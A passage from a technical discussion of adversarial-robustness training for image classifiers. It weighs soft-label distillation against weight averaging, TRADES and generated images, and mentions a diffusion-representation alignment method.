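A more probable reason is that soft labels have little left to add. They helped most by reducing the late decline in robust accuracy, and generated images remove that decline without a teacher. ADR's labels also added little to a large averaged network, or to averaging with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and the leading recipes combine averaging and TRADES with even larger networks. The label-smoothing test also supports this explanation, since a value of 0.1 helped only slightly and 0.4 gave 62.87%, practically the same as no smoothing.

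These results come from different settings, so they cannot rule out a benefit. The original images are the best place to look for one, because the network still trains on each of them hundreds of times. A run could apply the teacher's soft labels only to those images and not to the generated ones.

Distillation still has a separate role in passing robustness from large networks to small ones. Lee and Chung give the limited capacity of small networks as the main motivation for it, and their teachers include public networks from three of the groups in the table. Even for this purpose, distillation is hard to make routine, because a record-holding network can be a poor teacher. Averaging requires no teacher, only one number, which researchers have mostly copied since 2020.

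Newer work has also begun to take extra training signal from diffusion models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the diffusion model still generates images, but the classifier also learns during adversarial training to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's, which are partly robust themselves. This consistently improved results across the settings and data sets tested. The method is closer to distillation than to averaging, but the teacher has learned a different task and does not inherit the classifier's overfitting.
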